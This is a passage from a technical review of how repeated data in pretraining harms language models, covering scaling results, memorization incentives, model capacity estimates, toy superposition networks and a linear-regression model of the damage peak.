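The next table gives this figure for all six sizes at 20 tokens per parameter. Its values for clean loss and the rise in loss are approximate because they come from working back through the fitted curve.

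| Model | Share of parameters in embeddings | Clean loss (nats) | Rise at the worst repeat count (nats) | Compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34M | 85% | 4.81 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 48M | 81% | 4.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 63M | 77% | 4.02 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 93M | 73% | 3.66 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 153M | 63% | 3.31 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 344M | 51% | 2.93 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

Between the 34M and 344M models, the worst-case harm rises from 0.19 to 0.33 when measured in compute but falls by half when measured in nats. Both measurements are correct, because further gains become harder to get as models improve. The clean 34M model is 2.4 nats above the floor, and the clean 344M model is 0.56 nats above it. Repetition increases these distances by about 7% and 14%, respectively. Anywhere on this curve, a 1% increase in distance from the floor corresponds to about 3% of the compute.

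The compute figures depend on the floor of the fitted curve, and they are more uncertain for models closer to it. On the curve fitted by Chudnovsky and colleagues, the smallest model is more than four times as far from the floor as the largest, so its figure should be less uncertain, although they say the reverse. The clean runs deviate from the curve by up to about 0.015 nats. An error of that size would change the compute estimate by about 8% for the 344M model but only 2% for the 34M model.

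The most striking number in the paper is also the most sensitive to the floor. But the researchers checked that it holds when they leave individual runs out of the fit, and an 8% error could not explain the whole difference between 0.19 and 0.33.

The trend depends mainly on two models, because the harm hardly changes across the four smallest sizes and then rises at 153M and 344M. The researchers ran each setting once, and they ran the 344M model only at 20 tokens per parameter. Even with matched budgets, the models differ in more than size, since the 34M model has about 138 training tokens per non-embedding parameter and the 344M model has about 41.

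The 2022 results don't settle which model sizes are harmed most. With 10% repeated data, the worst reductions were similar across sizes. Effective size fell to 0.55 times the real size for models of 10M to 100M parameters and to roughly half for the 800M model. With 50% repeated data, effective size fell 50x for the 1.5M model and 10x for the 800M model, though the 50x figure is an extrapolation.

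Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, appear to find the opposite of the 2026 trend. They trained models of 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 20 tokens per non-embedding parameter, and drew half of those tokens from a pool that each model saw 8 times. On web text, the repeats raised the 45M model's loss by 0.032 bits per byte and the 1.2B model's by 0.022, about a third less. (Bits per byte measures loss averaged over bytes of text instead of tokens.) On code, the 1.2B model's loss rose by about a fifth less than the 45M model's. They ran each setting three times, and the harm was clearly above zero at every size.

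The two results mostly agree when expressed in the same unit. Chudnovsky and colleagues also found that the raw rise in loss shrank with size. Chai and Xiong fitted their own scaling law to clean runs on web text, and it predicts that over this range of sizes, the distance between the loss and its floor shrinks to between 42% and 54% of its starting value. The harm shrank only to about 67% of its starting value, so it became a larger share of the remaining distance. Measured in compute, the larger model probably lost more here as well. This conversion is rough because the law was fitted to models of at most 361 million parameters, and 8 repeats is far below the most harmful number for any of these sizes.

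### What else grows with the model

The answer to "do larger models suffer more?" also depends on what a researcher holds fixed. Chai and Xiong relate the rise in loss from a repeated pool to

z = (R − 1) × (total parameters) / (unique tokens in the pool)

The rise in loss grows roughly as f^1.63 × z^0.53, where f is the repeated fraction. If every model gets the same token budget, as in the 2022 experiment, a given repeat count gives every model the same pool. A model ten times larger then has ten times the z, and the formula predicts that its loss rises about 3.4 times as much. If the budget grows with the model, the pool grows too, and z hardly changes.

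This fits the initial rise in damage as models grow at 122 repeats. But the formula has no peak, so it can't describe the recovery at larger sizes, and Chai and Xiong fitted it only to a single model size and up to 32 repeats. Their test with 45M to 1.2B models roughly confirmed its prediction for budgets that grow with the model, but did not cover fixed budgets.

In experiments with a fixed pool of data, larger models tolerated fewer repeats. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* always uses a target corpus of 100 million tokens, which supplies 80% of the training text. With text derived from Wikipedia, a 35M-parameter model did better with 36 repeats than with 24, while an 80M model did better with 24. On Proof-Pile-2, a corpus of mathematical and scientific text, a 50M model did better with 16 repeats than with 8, while an 80M model did better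 with 8.

Using the repeat count that works best for a small model can substantially raise a larger model's loss. On a corpus of court decisions, the best repeat count for the 80M model gave a 520M model a loss 2.492 nats higher than 12 repeats did. On medical abstracts and papers from PubMed, the 80M model's best count gave a loss 0.854 nats higher than 8 repeats did. More repeats also meant longer training in these runs, so repetition may not account for all of the difference.

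The best repeat count can rise with model size, rather than fall, when the training budget grows with the model. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text, and repeated the specialist text up to 7 times. They gave every model the same number of tokens per parameter, more than 100, and increased the amount of unique specialist text with the budget. The best repeat count then rose mildly with model size, but it fell when they gave every model the same amount of training data.

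Li and colleagues write that earlier comparisons across model sizes did not hold tokens per parameter fixed. Chudnovsky and colleagues did hold it fixed, and still found that the most harmful repeat count falls as model size increases. The two results are compatible because they concern different counts. Li and colleagues found that about 3 to 6 repeats most improve predictions on the kind of text being repeated, while Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the count most harmful to predictions in general is 155 or more. A larger model could gain from a few more passes over specialist text and still reach its worst point at a lower repeat count than a smaller model.

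### When a larger model would actually do worse

A larger model can still be the better choice for a developer even when repetition harms it more, because its loss starts lower. In the 2026 runs, the worst repeat count raised the 344M model's loss to about 3.01 nats, but the 153M model trained without repeats had a loss of 3.31. For every neighbouring pair of sizes in the table, the larger model at its worst repeat count beat the smaller one trained without repeats, though the larger model also trained on more text.

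In the 2022 experiment, where every model trained on the same number of tokens, the margin was much smaller. The damaged 800M model did only slightly better than a clean 340M model, so the repeated data cancelled almost all the benefit of having more than twice the parameters. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which reports more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101M to 805M parameters, also finds that larger models overfit faster but still get more out of limited data.

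Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models grow. Repeated data would cause this only if its harm grew faster than the benefit of size. In terms of effective model size, doubling the parameters would have to cut the multiplier by more than half. For example, a 100M model with a multiplier of 0.9 performs like a clean 90M model. If a 200M model with the same repeats had a multiplier of 0.6, it would still perform better, like a clean 120M model. With a multiplier of 0.4, it would perform worse, like a clean 80M model.

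The reported figures for 10% repeated data are far from showing inverse scaling, where a larger model performs worse than a smaller one. At about 100 repeats, a 100M model is almost unharmed and an 800M model performs like a 400M model, so the ratio of effective size to actual size halves while actual size grows eightfold. Inverse scaling is more plausible with 50% repeated data. The 800M model's effective size drops to about 80 million parameters at its worst repeat count, and a 340M model would outperform it at the same count if it kept just a quarter of its own size.

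Inverse scaling is also more likely when unique data runs out. Chai and Xiong's fitted law for repeating a whole corpus predicts that, with only 500 million unique tokens, a model with 164 million parameters has the lowest loss. Within the range they studied, using more compute beyond that point raises the loss, whether through a larger model or more passes over the data.

Even real inverse scaling may not last as models keep growing. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and Tay (2022) extended the range of model sizes and training compute on eleven tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Only four of the tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell up to a certain model size and then rose. Those tasks have nothing to do with repeated data, but the 122-repeat curve may also miss a recovery, because it ends at about the size where one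 might begin.

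## Why training favours memorizing the repeated text

Training lowers the average loss over all the tokens a model sees, and every copy of a repeated document counts toward that average. A model can therefore reach a lower training loss by memorizing the repeated documents, even if it becomes worse at predicting everything else. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why a small pool of repeated data does so much damage, and they illustrate it with rough arithmetic.

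Suppose an 800M model gets 10% of its training tokens from a repeated pool. If it predicts the pool only as well as other text, its average loss is about 2.0 nats per token. If it memorizes the pool completely, its loss on those tokens falls to zero. Now suppose that memorizing weakens the model so badly that it predicts the remaining text like a model half its size, with a loss of 2.2 nats. Its average training loss is then

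0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly lower than 2.0, so the trade pays during training even though the model has become much worse on new text.

Training favours this trade because memorizing a token lowers the loss on it by the full 2.0 nats, while halving the size of the model raises the loss by only 0.2 nats per token. When one token in ten is repeated, the 2.0 nats gained on that token outweigh the total of 1.8 nats lost on the other nine.

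### How much damage can pay

The same calculation works for any repeated fraction f. If L is the clean loss and L′ is the loss on unique text after memorization, the average training loss falls when (1 − f) × L′ is less than L. In other words, memorizing pays as long as

L′ < L / (1 − f)

The table applies this limit to a model with a clean loss of 2.0 nats, assuming each halving of model size raises the loss by 0.2 nats. The last column gives the largest reductions in effective model size from the 2022 experiment.

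| Repeated fraction f | Loss on unique text at which memorizing stops paying | Reduction in model size this allows | Largest measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.06 nats | 1.24x | 1.15x |
| 10% | 2.22 nats | 2.2x | about 2x |
| 50% | 4.0 nats | about 1,000x | 10x (800M model) |
| 90% | 20 nats | no limit | 73x |

When 90% of the training data is repeated, the limit is far above 10.8 nats, the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens. Memorizing the repeated text would therefore lower the overall training loss even if it left the model guessing uniformly on the rest of the data.

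At 3% and 10%, the measured damage is close to the limit, but this match depends on the assumed 0.2 nats per halving, so it doesn't show that training pushes models right up to the limit. With the flatter scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the limits would be about 1.5x and 4x. At 50%, the measured damage is about a hundred times smaller than the table's limit.

Comparing losses directly avoids this conversion. With 10% repeated data, memorizing the repeated text lowers the average training loss until the loss on unique text has risen by 11%. In the runs of Chudnovsky and colleagues, the loss on unique text never rose by more than 4.2%. For their 344M model, the limit was 3.26 nats, but the most harmful repeat count raised the loss only to about 3.01. The measurements are all consistent with the incentive argument, but the limit is too loose to be of much use in predicting the amount of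 damage.

The limit may partly explain why larger models can waste a larger share of their compute. It allows the same 11% rise at every size, but that rise wastes a larger share of compute when a model is already close to the floor of the scaling curve. On the curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted, the limit corresponds to wasting 46% of the compute for the 34M model and 76% for the 344M model. The measured figures were 19% and 33%, both roughly two-fifths of the limit.

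### What pays and what training finds

The incentive argument compares two finished models, but gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a model's parameters in small steps that each reduce the loss from its current value. These steps may never reach the better of the two models, or may take a long time to reach it.

The argument also assumes that memorizing the pool makes the model's other predictions worse. If the model could memorize the pool without getting worse at anything else, its average loss would be 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, much better than 1.98. The incentive therefore favours memorization but not the damage, and a separate explanation is needed for why the damage is so large.

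Experiments with small models trained on arithmetic show that a model large enough to memorize its data may still learn a general rule first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible questions for training and the rest for testing. A model can answer the training questions by memorizing the answers or by learning how to divide, but only learning how to divide helps with the test questions.

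Spare capacity alone does not seem to be enough to cause memorization. Many of the smaller models learned the training and test questions together instead of memorizing the table first, even when their estimated capacity exceeded the table's size. Larger models showed grokking, in which a model fits its training data long before it starts to generalize.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and learning the rule. They measured how long each model took to learn division and how long it took to memorize an equally large table of random answers. Grokking started at about the model size where memorizing became as fast as learning the rule. Across the ten primes they tested, these two sizes rose together (a rank correlation of 0.988), although grokking typically started at a size about a third smaller than the one where the speeds matched.

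Once a model has learned division, it gains nothing more by memorizing the answers. Repeated text is different because no general knowledge of English predicts a particular web page perfectly, so a model can still gain by memorizing the page after it has learned the general patterns. The arithmetic results suggest that how quickly a model can memorize a pool matters as well as how much it would gain.

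### Pools that are too large, small enough, or in between

If the repeated text makes up a fixed fraction f of the training tokens, the incentive to memorize it is the same at every repeat count. Memorizing a pool that supplies 10% of the tokens saves 10% of the loss, whether the pool holds a billion tokens or a million. So the incentive alone can't explain why the harm peaks at a middling repeat count. But with more repeats, the model has less text to store and more chances to learn it.

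Hernandez and colleagues give an example of each harmless extreme, both with a repeated fraction of 10%. In one, the model sees 5% of the data twice. On their budget of 100 billion tokens, that is a pool of 5 billion tokens, which may be more than the model can hold, and seeing it twice is too little to memorize it anyway. In the other, the model sees 0.01% of the data 1,000 times. It memorizes this pool of 10 million tokens, but storing so small a pool takes little capacity.

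The researchers suspect that the harm peaks when the model can memorize the repeated text but needs a large share of its capacity to do so. They did not measure that share, and they list measuring it as future work.

An experiment with invented biographies supports the claim that storing a tiny pool of repeated text takes little of a model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up people with randomly chosen birth dates, universities and employers, then estimated how many bits of this information the models had learned. In one test, seven-eighths of the training tokens repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, and the remaining eighth described the people whose details the researchers wanted the model to learn. With 100 exposures to each person in this second group, the model learned as much about them as it did without the repetitive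 text.

The speed of memorization may also explain why the harm sets in fairly suddenly as the pool shrinks. Song and Ye found that memorization time depended mainly on the share of a model's capacity that the data would fill. It grew exponentially with that share:

passes needed ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 × share)

In their set-up, data that fills 10% of the model's capacity takes about 37 passes to memorize, and data that fills half of it takes about 3,100. When f is fixed, doubling the size of the pool halves the number of passes the model gets but steeply raises the number it needs. So a model can go from memorizing almost none of the pool to memorizing nearly all of it over a modest range of repeat counts. These numbers come from random answers to arithmetic questions, so they shouldn't be applied directly to text.

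### How much can a model store?

Testing the capacity explanation requires an estimate of how much information a model can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. Random strings have no grammar or other pattern to learn, so a model that predicts its training strings better than chance must have memorized something about them.

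The amount memorized is the total information in the strings minus the bits needed to encode them using the trained model. If the model gives a token probability p, a good compression scheme needs about −log₂(p) bits for it. This is almost zero for a perfectly memorized token and the full 11 bits for a token the model can only guess.

Morris and colleagues repeated this with larger and larger sets of strings. Each model memorized small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the total amount memorized stopped growing. They took the highest total as the model's capacity. Capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average over 16 model shapes was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added little. The researchers call the measurement a lower bound because the trained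 models may not store the strings as efficiently as possible.

The same team then trained models on real web text, cut into 64-token sequences and carefully deduplicated. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, peaked where the two matched, and then fell rapidly. This is known as double descent. They suggest it may happen because a model that can no longer store every sequence separately has to find patterns that many sequences share.

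If a pool of repeated text did the most harm for the same reason, the most harmful pool should contain about as much information as the model can store.

### How full does the worst pool make the model?

None of these papers reports what share of a model's capacity the worst pool fills, but their figures allow a rough estimate. To memorize a text, a model has to store only the information that its general knowledge of language doesn't supply. A clean model's loss on that text measures this amount. One nat is 1.44 bits, so a loss of 2.0 nats per token means storing about 2.9 bits per token.

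For the 800M model in the 2022 experiment, the worst pool held about 100 million tokens, or 290 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 2.9 billion bits, so the pool would fill about 10% of its capacity. For the 344M model in the 2026 experiment, the worst pool held about 4.4 million tokens. At roughly 3.0 nats per token, that is 19 million bits, or about 1.6% of the model's capacity of 1.24 billion bits.

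The estimates depend on the capacity figure, and 3.6 bits per parameter may be too high for text that appears only 100 or so times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The table shows the estimated shares for each of these figures.

| Assumed capacity per parameter | 800M model, 2022 | 344M model, 2026 |
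|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits (random strings) | 10% | 1.6% |
| 2 bits (facts seen 1,000 times) | 18% | 2.8% |
| 1 bit (facts seen 100 times) | 36% | 5.6% |

Leaving out the 344M model's embedding parameters would roughly double its figures. On the most generous assumptions, the worst pool fills about a third of the 800M model's capacity and about a tenth of the 344M model's. A third could fairly count as the "large fraction" that Hernandez and colleagues had in mind, but a tenth is harder to describe that way.

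The true capacity could also be much higher than any of these figures, which would make the shares smaller. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the narrowest network that could memorize every fact. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts.

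That result is weak evidence about a pool repeated 100 times, because Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 passes over the facts. Their comparison also leaves out the embedding table, which grew with the number of facts. The result is best read as a warning that any figure for bits per parameter depends on the training procedure as well as the model.

### Why "the memory is full" isn't enough

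These estimates don't rule out competition for capacity. 90 billion fresh tokens contain about 90 times as much information as an 800M model can hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. A model of that size trained on them probably has little spare capacity, so memorizing even a small pool of repeated text may displace other information.

However, the damage is much larger than the share of capacity the pool seems to need. If storing the pool took up 10% of an 800M model and left the rest untouched, the model should perform roughly like a clean one with 720 million parameters, but it performed like one with 400 million. The 1-bit figure brings the pool's share much closer to the damage, so this objection depends partly on how inefficiently models store text after about 100 passes.

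The effect of longer training is harder to reconcile with a fixed memory limit. Dividing the information in the pool by the capacity of the model gives

share of capacity = f × (training tokens per parameter) × (bits per token) / (R × bits stored per parameter)

In the 2026 runs, the most harmful pool size for a given model grew with the length of training, while the most harmful repeat count R hardly changed. A longer run doesn't add parameters, so if the damage peaked when the pool reached a fixed share of the model's capacity, the most harmful pool size should have stayed the same and the most harmful repeat count should have risen.

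This also accounts for most of the gap between 10% and 1.6%. The 800M model trained on 125 tokens per parameter, about six times the 344M model's 20, and the two shares also differ by a factor of about six. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, storage depended on how often the model saw each fact. The worst repeat count, which sets how often a model sees each document, hardly changed, so it is hard to defend the capacity explanation by arguing that longer training lets a model store more per parameter.

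Allen-Zhu and Li also found that extra data can do great harm without taking up much storage. They again drew seven-eighths of the tokens from other biographies, but this time the biographies covered 100 million people, so the model rarely saw the same person more than once or twice and learned almost nothing about them. With 100 exposures to the people the researchers wanted it to learn about, the model still stored only about a twentieth as much information on those people as it did without the extra text.

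This harm differs from that in the repetition experiments, because the extra text hardly repeated and the researchers measured stored facts instead of loss on new text. The damage also shrank with training. After 1,000 exposures, the model stored nearly as much as one trained for 100 exposures without the extra text, which stored 1.3 times as much. The extra biographies seem to have slowed learning more than they used up the model's capacity, so a drop in what a model learns doesn't prove that it stored something else instead.

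Memorization could also cause harm out of proportion to the storage it uses by disturbing parameters that general skills rely on, or by displacing mechanisms that matter more than their size suggests. The peak may not be specific to language models, since Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced a similar one with linear regression.

### Toy networks that store examples or features

Researchers can see displacement directly in very small networks. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two and then reconstruct the list. Each number represents a feature, a property that many data points can share. A feature is active in about one data point in 1,000, so a typical data point has about ten active features.

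The network multiplies its input x by a matrix W to get the two hidden numbers, then uses the same matrix in reverse to reconstruct the input:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here b is a set of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Because two features are rarely active at once, the network can represent more features than it has hidden numbers. Researchers call this superposition. When training data is plentiful, the network represents five features as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon and mostly ignores the other 9,995.

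With a small training set, the network instead gives each example its own direction in the two-number space, so it can reconstruct the training data without having learned the features that new data would share. When plotted, the examples sit at evenly spaced points around a circle, while the directions for the features form a disorderly scatter.

As the training set grows, the network switches from storing examples to storing features, and the average test loss has a bump at the transition. The bump is relevant to text because the data contained no mislabeled examples or added noise. Henighan and colleagues attribute it to the unavoidable errors from compressing 10,000 features into two numbers. In tests on a slightly wider network, longer training made the bump larger, while very strong weight decay removed it.

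Two outside researchers reproduced the main pattern. Adam Jermyn, then working independently, found that the network again switched from memorizing examples to learning general features. But it needed about 20,000 data points to learn those features, compared with 5,000 in the original runs. His test loss reached 5,000 in the middle range of dataset sizes, while the original peaked at about 1.01. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, found double descent again after changing the number of features, how often they were active and the loss function. The transition seems to be robust, but the height of the test loss peak in any one set of runs means little.

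### When a repeated example replaces a feature

Jermyn then tested the effect of repeating data points, in an extension published with the work of Henighan and colleagues. He started with 30,000 data points, enough for the network to learn its usual five features, and included one of the points several times. Two or three copies changed little, but with five copies the network represented the repeated point and only four of the features.

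When several points were repeated, each one the network stored replaced a general feature. With more than five repeated points, the network stored five of them and none of the general features. Those five points used all of its capacity, even though almost all of its training data was still fresh.

Jermyn estimated how many copies this takes by comparing the benefit of storing a data point with the benefit of learning a feature. In his notation, T is the number of data points, N is the number of features, p is the probability that a feature is active in a given data point, and A is the feature's typical strength. Elsewhere, T and N refer to tokens and parameters.

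- A feature is active in about T × p data points, so learning it reduces the total loss by roughly A × T × p.
- A data point has about N × p active features. If it appears R times, storing it reduces the total loss by roughly R × A × N × p.

Storing the data point has the larger benefit when R × N is greater than T, or

R > T / N

The strength and frequency of the features cancel out. For example, with 100,000 data points and 10,000 features, each active with probability p = 0.001, each feature is active in about 100 data points and each data point has about 10 active features. Memorizing a data point that appears ten times then helps the model as much as learning one feature.

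Because this argument ignores constant factors, it predicts only that the threshold is proportional to T/N. Jermyn compared it with trained networks that had either 10,000 or 1,000 features. When T/N was large, the boundary between points the networks memorized and points they didn't was close to

R = 0.4 × T / N

When T/N was small, the networks needed more than T/N copies. The results were noisy, partly because networks with only two hidden numbers are hard to train. Near the boundary, some networks stored a repeated point for a while and then lost it, another sign that the benefit of storing something doesn't fully determine what training will do.

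The toy network may explain the peak in larger models. Below the threshold, repeated points displace no features. Far above it, with the repeated fraction held fixed, only a few distinct points repeat, so they can displace only a few features. The harm should be worst just above the threshold, where the most distinct points repeat often enough for the network to store them. This prediction extrapolates from Jermyn's results, because he did not vary the number of copies at a fixed repeated fraction.

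The toy network also shows how the harm could be out of proportion to the amount of data memorized. It has room for only five items, so a single memorized example can displace a fifth of what it has learned. If general skills in a language model depend on a few important mechanisms, displacing one could do just as much damage. But language models have hundreds or thousands of hidden dimensions, and Henighan and colleagues themselves call the idea behind their toy networks naive and probably too simple.

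Jermyn's formula does not fit the language experiments well. It predicts that memorization requires more copies when there is more training data. In the 2026 runs, the most harmful repeat count hardly changed with longer training, and it fell for larger models even though they trained on more text. The formula can't explain that fall because it has no term for network size. The count at which memorization begins differs from the count at which harm peaks, but the toy account implies that the two should be close.

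## A linear regression that reproduces the damage peak

Repeated data can produce the same kind of peak in a much simpler model than a neural network. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, and ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the training examples. The model has no attention heads or layers, and a formula gives the best weights directly, without gradual training. Chudnovsky and colleagues used it to check whether the peak in their language models was specific to transformers.

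### A learner that sees part of its input

In this set-up, each example consists of p input numbers, drawn at random from a bell curve, and an answer, which is a weighted sum of all p inputs with no noise. The learner is given only the first m inputs, so it can't represent the true rule however much data it has (statisticians call this misspecification).

The training set has n unique examples plus d examples that each appear r times, for a total of n + rd rows. The variable m stands for the size of a language model.

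The hidden inputs act like noise, even though the answers contain none. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, separate two effects. The learner can never predict the part of the answer that depends on the hidden inputs, which sets a floor under its test loss. In addition, the hidden inputs in any finite training set happen to line up slightly with the visible ones, and least squares adjusts the weights to fit these coincidences. They don't recur in new data, so the adjustments add error. With m visible inputs and n different examples, the added error is the floor multiplied by

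(m/n) / (1 − m/n)

For 50 visible inputs and 1,000 examples, this factor is about 0.053. It shrinks as n grows, because coincidences in different examples mostly cancel.

### Twenty copies and twenty examples

Repeating a training example doesn't average out its coincidences. Suppose a model predicts wheat yields from rainfall and temperature but has no data on soil quality, and one very wet field happens to have rich soil. Twenty copies of that record all pair heavy rain with the same high yield, so the model overestimates the benefit of rain. If the records came from twenty different wet fields, some would have rich soil and others poor, and the estimate would be closer to the truth.

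The combined error of r different examples has r times the variance of a single error, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. With r copies of one example, the combined error is r times the single error, so its variance is r² times as large.

Survey researchers face this problem when their data contain duplicate records. Sarracino and Mikucka (2017), in *Bias and efficiency loss in regression estimates due to duplicated observations*, measured the effect in simulated regressions. When seven records each appeared five times, making up 2% of the sample, they found an 11% to 20% probability of a biased estimate. The best remedies were to drop the extra copies or to divide each record's weight by the number of times it appeared.

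Duplicates can also make the damage they do harder to detect. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, studied regression on correlated examples, of which exact copies are an extreme case. They found that generalized cross-validation, a standard way to estimate test error from the training data alone, gives wrong estimates in this setting.

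### The test-loss formula

For a given set of visible inputs, Chudnovsky and colleagues derive the expected test loss, measured as mean squared error:

test loss = ‖β_out‖² × [1 + tr((C_u + rC_d)⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d) (C_u + rC_d)⁻¹)]

- ‖β_out‖² is the sum of the squared true weights on the hidden inputs. This is the floor, and the 1 in the brackets accounts for it.
- C_u and C_d are m-by-m matrices. They describe how much the unique examples, and the repeated examples counted once each, constrain the learner's weights in each direction.
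- C_u + rC_d is the constraint from the whole training set. A copy counts as much here as a fresh example. The formula uses the inverse, so a stronger constraint reduces the error.
- C_u + r²C_d measures the accidental error that the training set feeds into the weights. It contains r² because the copies share the same hidden inputs.
- tr, the trace, adds up the resulting error over the m directions.

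If each copy kept its visible inputs but had new hidden ones, the middle factor would also be C_u + rC_d. It would cancel one inverse and leave tr((C_u + rC_d)⁻¹), which only falls as r grows. The harm therefore comes entirely from the extra r in the middle factor.

The researchers compared the formula with least-squares fits to simulated data, and the two agreed to within numerical precision. Under the formula, more copies never reduce the loss when n, d and m stay fixed, although the researchers describe the loss as rising and then falling with r in that case. The loss does peak as r increases when the total number of repeated rows, rd, stays fixed, so that more copies mean fewer distinct examples. The language-model experiments also kept the total amount of repeated data fixed.

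### A worked case

A simplified case, which is not in the paper, shows where the peak comes from. Assume that the unique examples constrain every direction equally, so that C_u is n times the identity matrix. Assume also that the d repeated examples are perpendicular to one another and that each has squared length m, the average for inputs of this kind. (This requires d to be no larger than m.) The loss above the floor, as a multiple of the floor, is then

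excess loss = (m − d)/n + d(n + r²m)/(n + rm)²

The first term covers the directions without a repeated example, and the second covers the d directions with one.

This example has 50 visible inputs, 900 unique examples and 100 repeated rows, so repeats make up 10% of the data. With 1,000 different examples instead, the excess loss would be 50/1,000, or 0.05. The table's third column measures memorization by showing how much of the hidden part of a repeated example's answer the fitted weights reproduce. The fourth shows how much error each repeated example adds compared with leaving it out.

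| Copies of each example (r) | Distinct repeated examples (d) | Share of hidden part memorized | Error added per repeated example | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 10% | about 0 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 20 | 22% | 0.0005 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 10 | 36% | 0.0019 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 5 | 53% | 0.0047 | 0.079 |
| 50 | 2 | 74% | 0.0098 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 1 | 85% | 0.0133 | 0.069 |

Going from 10 copies to 20 halves the number of repeated examples but makes each about 2.5 times as harmful, so the total harm rises. Going from 50 to 100 also halves their number but makes each only about 1.4 times as harmful, so the total harm falls.

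The harm per example levels off because there is a limit to what memorization can change. The copies pull the weights toward the example's answer with strength rm, while the unique examples resist with strength n. When rm is small compared with n, extra copies pull the weights further and further off. When rm is much larger, the fit already reproduces the answer almost exactly, and more copies make little difference. The two strengths are equal at r = n/m, which is 18 copies here. The total peaks slightly later, at

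r = (n/m) × (n + 3m)/(n − m) ≈ 22

At very high repeat counts, the excess loss would return to 0.056, the figure for the 900 unique examples alone, so a tiny pool of repeated examples only wastes training rows. A medium-sized pool does more harm. With 20 copies of each repeated example, the excess loss is 0.079, and the learner would do better without the repeated rows. A clean training set of about 630 examples would give the same loss, so the repeats are equivalent to losing 37% of the data. If the copies had shared only their visible inputs, the excess loss would have been 0.053.

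Random inputs would change these numbers somewhat. The formula from Hastie and colleagues gives a clean baseline of 0.053 instead of 0.05. The simplification is least reliable when a heavily repeated pool has nearly as many examples as the learner has weights. Such a pool is close to its own double descent threshold and would do much more harm than the simplified formula predicts. This probably helps explain another result from the simulations. When Chudnovsky and colleagues held the number of copies fixed and varied the pool size, the harm peaked at an intermediate size, which grew as the learner trained on more inputs.

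### The case for a purely statistical explanation

In the regression, a damage peak requires only a learner that can't capture everything in its data and a few examples that count far more than the others. A damage peak can therefore occur without attention heads, depth, circuits, gradient descent or mislabeled data.

The regression also shows how memorization can do far more harm than its share of storage would suggest, which is hard to explain if the problem is that the model's memory is full. In the worked case, the worst pool has only 5 examples, and the learner has 50 weights. Those examples still waste more than a third of the data, because fitting their chance patterns distorts weights that every other prediction uses.

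Other simple models show a similar conflict. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) examines models that must learn a general rule while memorizing facts, which make up 10% of their examples in one test. No amount of regularization kept the error of a single-layer perceptron, a linear classifier, reasonably low on both the rule and the facts.

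However, a peak alone is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. With a fixed budget of repeated tokens, a peak appears whenever each doubling of the repeat count at first more than doubles the harm per document and later less than doubles it. The toy networks of Henighan and colleagues could produce a peak by replacing whole features, without the gradual distortion in the regression. The regression shows that a peak can occur without damage to special circuits, but such damage could still cause the peak in language models.

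### Where the regression and the language models part ways

The simplified regression gets the position of the peak wrong. Its worst repeat count is close to n/m, the number of unique examples per weight, and the nearest equivalent in a language model is training tokens per parameter. Chudnovsky and colleagues kept tokens per parameter constant in their main comparison across sizes, so the worst repeat count should have stayed the same, but it fell ninefold from the smallest model to the largest. Across their training budgets, tokens per parameter varied by a factor of 16, so the worst repeat count should have risen about 16-fold with longer training, but it hardly changed. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count would explain some of the ninefold fall, but not the weak effect of training length.

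Chudnovsky and colleagues see more agreement, pointing out that the worst pool grows with m, as it did with model size in their language models. They also read the formulas as suggesting that the number of unique examples matters little, and compare this with the weak effect of training length. In the simplified case, though, it is the worst pool size that stays the same with more data, the reverse of what happened in the language models. When repeats make up 10% of the rows, that size is about a ninth of m.

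The 2022 experiment is a better match. It trained every model on the same number of tokens, so larger models had fewer tokens per parameter, and the regression correctly predicts that the harmful repeat counts fall with model size. But it predicts that they fall in inverse proportion to model size, while the edges of the measured band fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of model size.

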